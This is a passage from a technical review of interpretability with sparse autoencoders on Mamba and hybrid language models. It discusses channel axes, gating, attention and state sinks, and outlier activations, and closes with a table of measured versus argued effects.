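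Most of the preference for the original axes seems to be learned. In pairs of Pythia models, their advantage averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 after. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimiser may be responsible, since it scales the update to each weight separately. That explanation would apply to any architecture trained with Adam.

Evidence from inside the block is less direct. Airlangga and colleagues' long-memory channels affect recall. Jiang and Zhang found channels in Mamba-130M that respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as the start of a text, and silencing them raised the loss shortly after the start by 3.76 nats more than silencing random channels. But neither result shows that single channels are better units than other directions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's edits worked with directions averaged over the whole vector, not restricted to one channel.

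A control by Jiang and Zhang suggests that some of this specialisation belongs to whole layers. In Mamba-2.8B, about 29% of channels specialised in the start of a text, and when the researchers averaged random groups of up to 64 channels, 29–30% of the groups still did. Averaging should blur channels that differ from each other, so many channels in the same layer probably respond alike. Applying de Varda and colleagues' rotation test to the recurrence's input would show whether its axes are special. Comparing SAE features with the best single channels would show whether a dictionary is worth training there.

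### Multiplication inside the block

Researchers can train separate dictionaries on the attention and MLP outputs of a Pythia layer. Wang and colleagues note that a Mamba block combines the functions of attention and the MLP. The block multiplies the output of its recurrence by a gate computed from the current token.

An SAE represents a vector as a sum of features, but a gated block multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate, and the product of two sums contains a term for every pair. Suppose the recurrence contributes 2 to a channel for French text and 1 for a legal topic, while the gate, ignoring its nonlinear function, is the sum of 0.5 for a noun and 0.3 for the start of a clause. The output is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, which is the sum of the four products 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. A dictionary trained on the block's output might learn a feature for each common combination, such as "noun in French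 text", instead of separate features for nouns and French text.

In Jiang and Zhang's experiments on Mamba-2, setting the gate to zero and silencing the signal it multiplies had identical effects in every test, because a product is zero if either factor is. These tests therefore can't show which factor carries a feature. Finding out requires changing the gate without removing the output.

In Mamba-130M, holding the gate open at a constant value raised the loss by 26.6 nats more for the boundary channels than for random channels, compared with 3.76 nats more when the gate was closed. The gate apparently suppresses much of what the boundary channels would otherwise contribute. A dictionary trained just before the gate could therefore contain features that rarely reach the residual stream, while one trained after it would mix those features with the gate's own information. Training dictionaries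 on the pre-gate activations, the gate values, and their product would show the difference.

Gating causes the same problem in other models, including Qwen3.5, which gates its attention layers, and the many transformers with gated MLPs. Having no separate MLP is more specific to Mamba, and it means that a transcoder for the whole block has no access to the recurrent state. That should matter less for an SAE on the residual stream, which only has to represent the result of the computation.

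### Attention sinks and outlier activations

The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to one, even when none of those tokens is useful. Many heads put the excess on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Attention sinks often have massive activations, a few numbers orders of magnitude larger than usual. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its vector was very long in most of their models.

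Tokens with unusually long activation vectors are a serious problem for an SAE trained on squared error. If one vector in 128 is 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for 10,000 / 10,127, or about 99%, of the total squared length. Training can then reduce the loss more by reconstructing that one vector better than by finding features for ordinary text.

An outlier that is equally large at every token is much less harmful. If a value is always close to 100, the SAE's bias b_pre can subtract 100 and leave only the variation. If it is 100 at one token in 128 and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.8, so subtracting the average barely helps. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that outlier channels in transformers, which appear early in training, tend to have a shifted average rather than a wider spread, so rare, token-specific outliers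 are the greater concern.

Mamba also has outliers. *Mamba-PTQ* (2024) found them in less than 1% of channels at the inputs to the largest linear layers of Mamba-130M, and described them as important for accuracy. In the residual stream, Wang and Reid found one coordinate that reached 128 times the median size in Mamba-2 and 172 times in Mamba-3. Mamba-1 and the hybrid Nemotron had no single dominant coordinate. Delisle and Tan's warning about reconstruction scores may therefore apply to comparisons of Pythia with Mamba-1, although Mamba-1 could still have a dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

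Mamba has no weights that must add up to one, but it still treats the first token differently. Jiang and Zhang describe a "state sink", in which boundary tokens get unusually large step sizes and so write strongly to the state. Units with this property hardly overlapped with those that other sink measures selected, including one based on activation outliers. The overlap was 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 by chance, so a strong write at the first token does not guarantee a massive activation there.

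These units also help the models retrieve information. When Jiang and Zhang silenced them in the largest Mamba and Mamba-2 models, successful retrieval of a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text fell from all 30 trials to none. Silencing one random set of the same size did no harm.

In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that Falcon-Mamba-7B's implicit attention to the first token grows with depth. They also proved that, in a simplified Mamba with fixed parameters, the first token's direction tends towards a single coordinate axis and later tokens converge on that token's direction or its opposite. If this convergence were complete, one direction would dominate the residual stream and an SAE would have little else to learn.

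However, the proofs rest on incompatible assumptions. In the first, each channel's step size depends on a different coordinate, while in the second, all channels share one step size, which means the first token does not move at all. The theory gives a possible reason for a dominant direction in deep Mamba models, but it does not show that trained models develop one.

Massive activations follow a more regular pattern in hybrids. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the token that received the most attention and recorded its largest activation in each layer. In models with attention in one layer out of twelve, this activation peaked just before an attention layer at least 99.4% of the time, for all five kinds of recurrent layer they tested. When they trained small Gated DeltaNet hybrids with the attention layer in different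 places, the peak moved with it.

The more attention layers a model has, the less the activation falls between peaks. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet models, activation in the layers between peaks averaged 18% of the peak when every twelfth layer used attention, and 78% when every third layer did. The pattern of peaks and plateaus also appeared in 12 public models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H. Adding an output gate to the attention layers made the activations much smaller but did not remove them. This could help explain why the Qwen team reported the most outliers in two Qwen3 models, which lack that gate.

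In Qwen3.5, the outliers should be largest after the third recurrent layer of each group, just before attention. An SAE there could score differently from SAEs on neighbouring layers even if it described ordinary text equally well, which is another reason to exclude outlier tokens when comparing layers. But removing the outliers from the model itself would be a mistake, because average accuracy fell by 22% to 64% when Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates before each attention layer. Delisle and Tan's method is safer because it leaves the model unchanged.

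### Measured and argued effects

| Difference | Where it matters | Measured | Only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | Recurrent state | Mamba loses details, especially numbers | Features overlap more in Mamba's state |
| Decay | Recurrent state | Channels forget at very different rates | A dictionary mixes content with age |
| Channel axes | Inside the block | Some groups of channels have specific effects | Features align with single channels |
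| Residual-stream axes | Residual stream | A weak preference, similar in Mamba and transformers | Adam causes the preference |
| Gate and no separate MLP | Block output | The gate suppresses large contributions from some channels | A dictionary learns combinations instead of causes |
| Outliers | Residual stream, especially before attention layers in hybrids | Outliers occur in SSMs and hybrids, and distort SAE scores in transformers | They distort SAEs on SSMs and hybrids in the same way |
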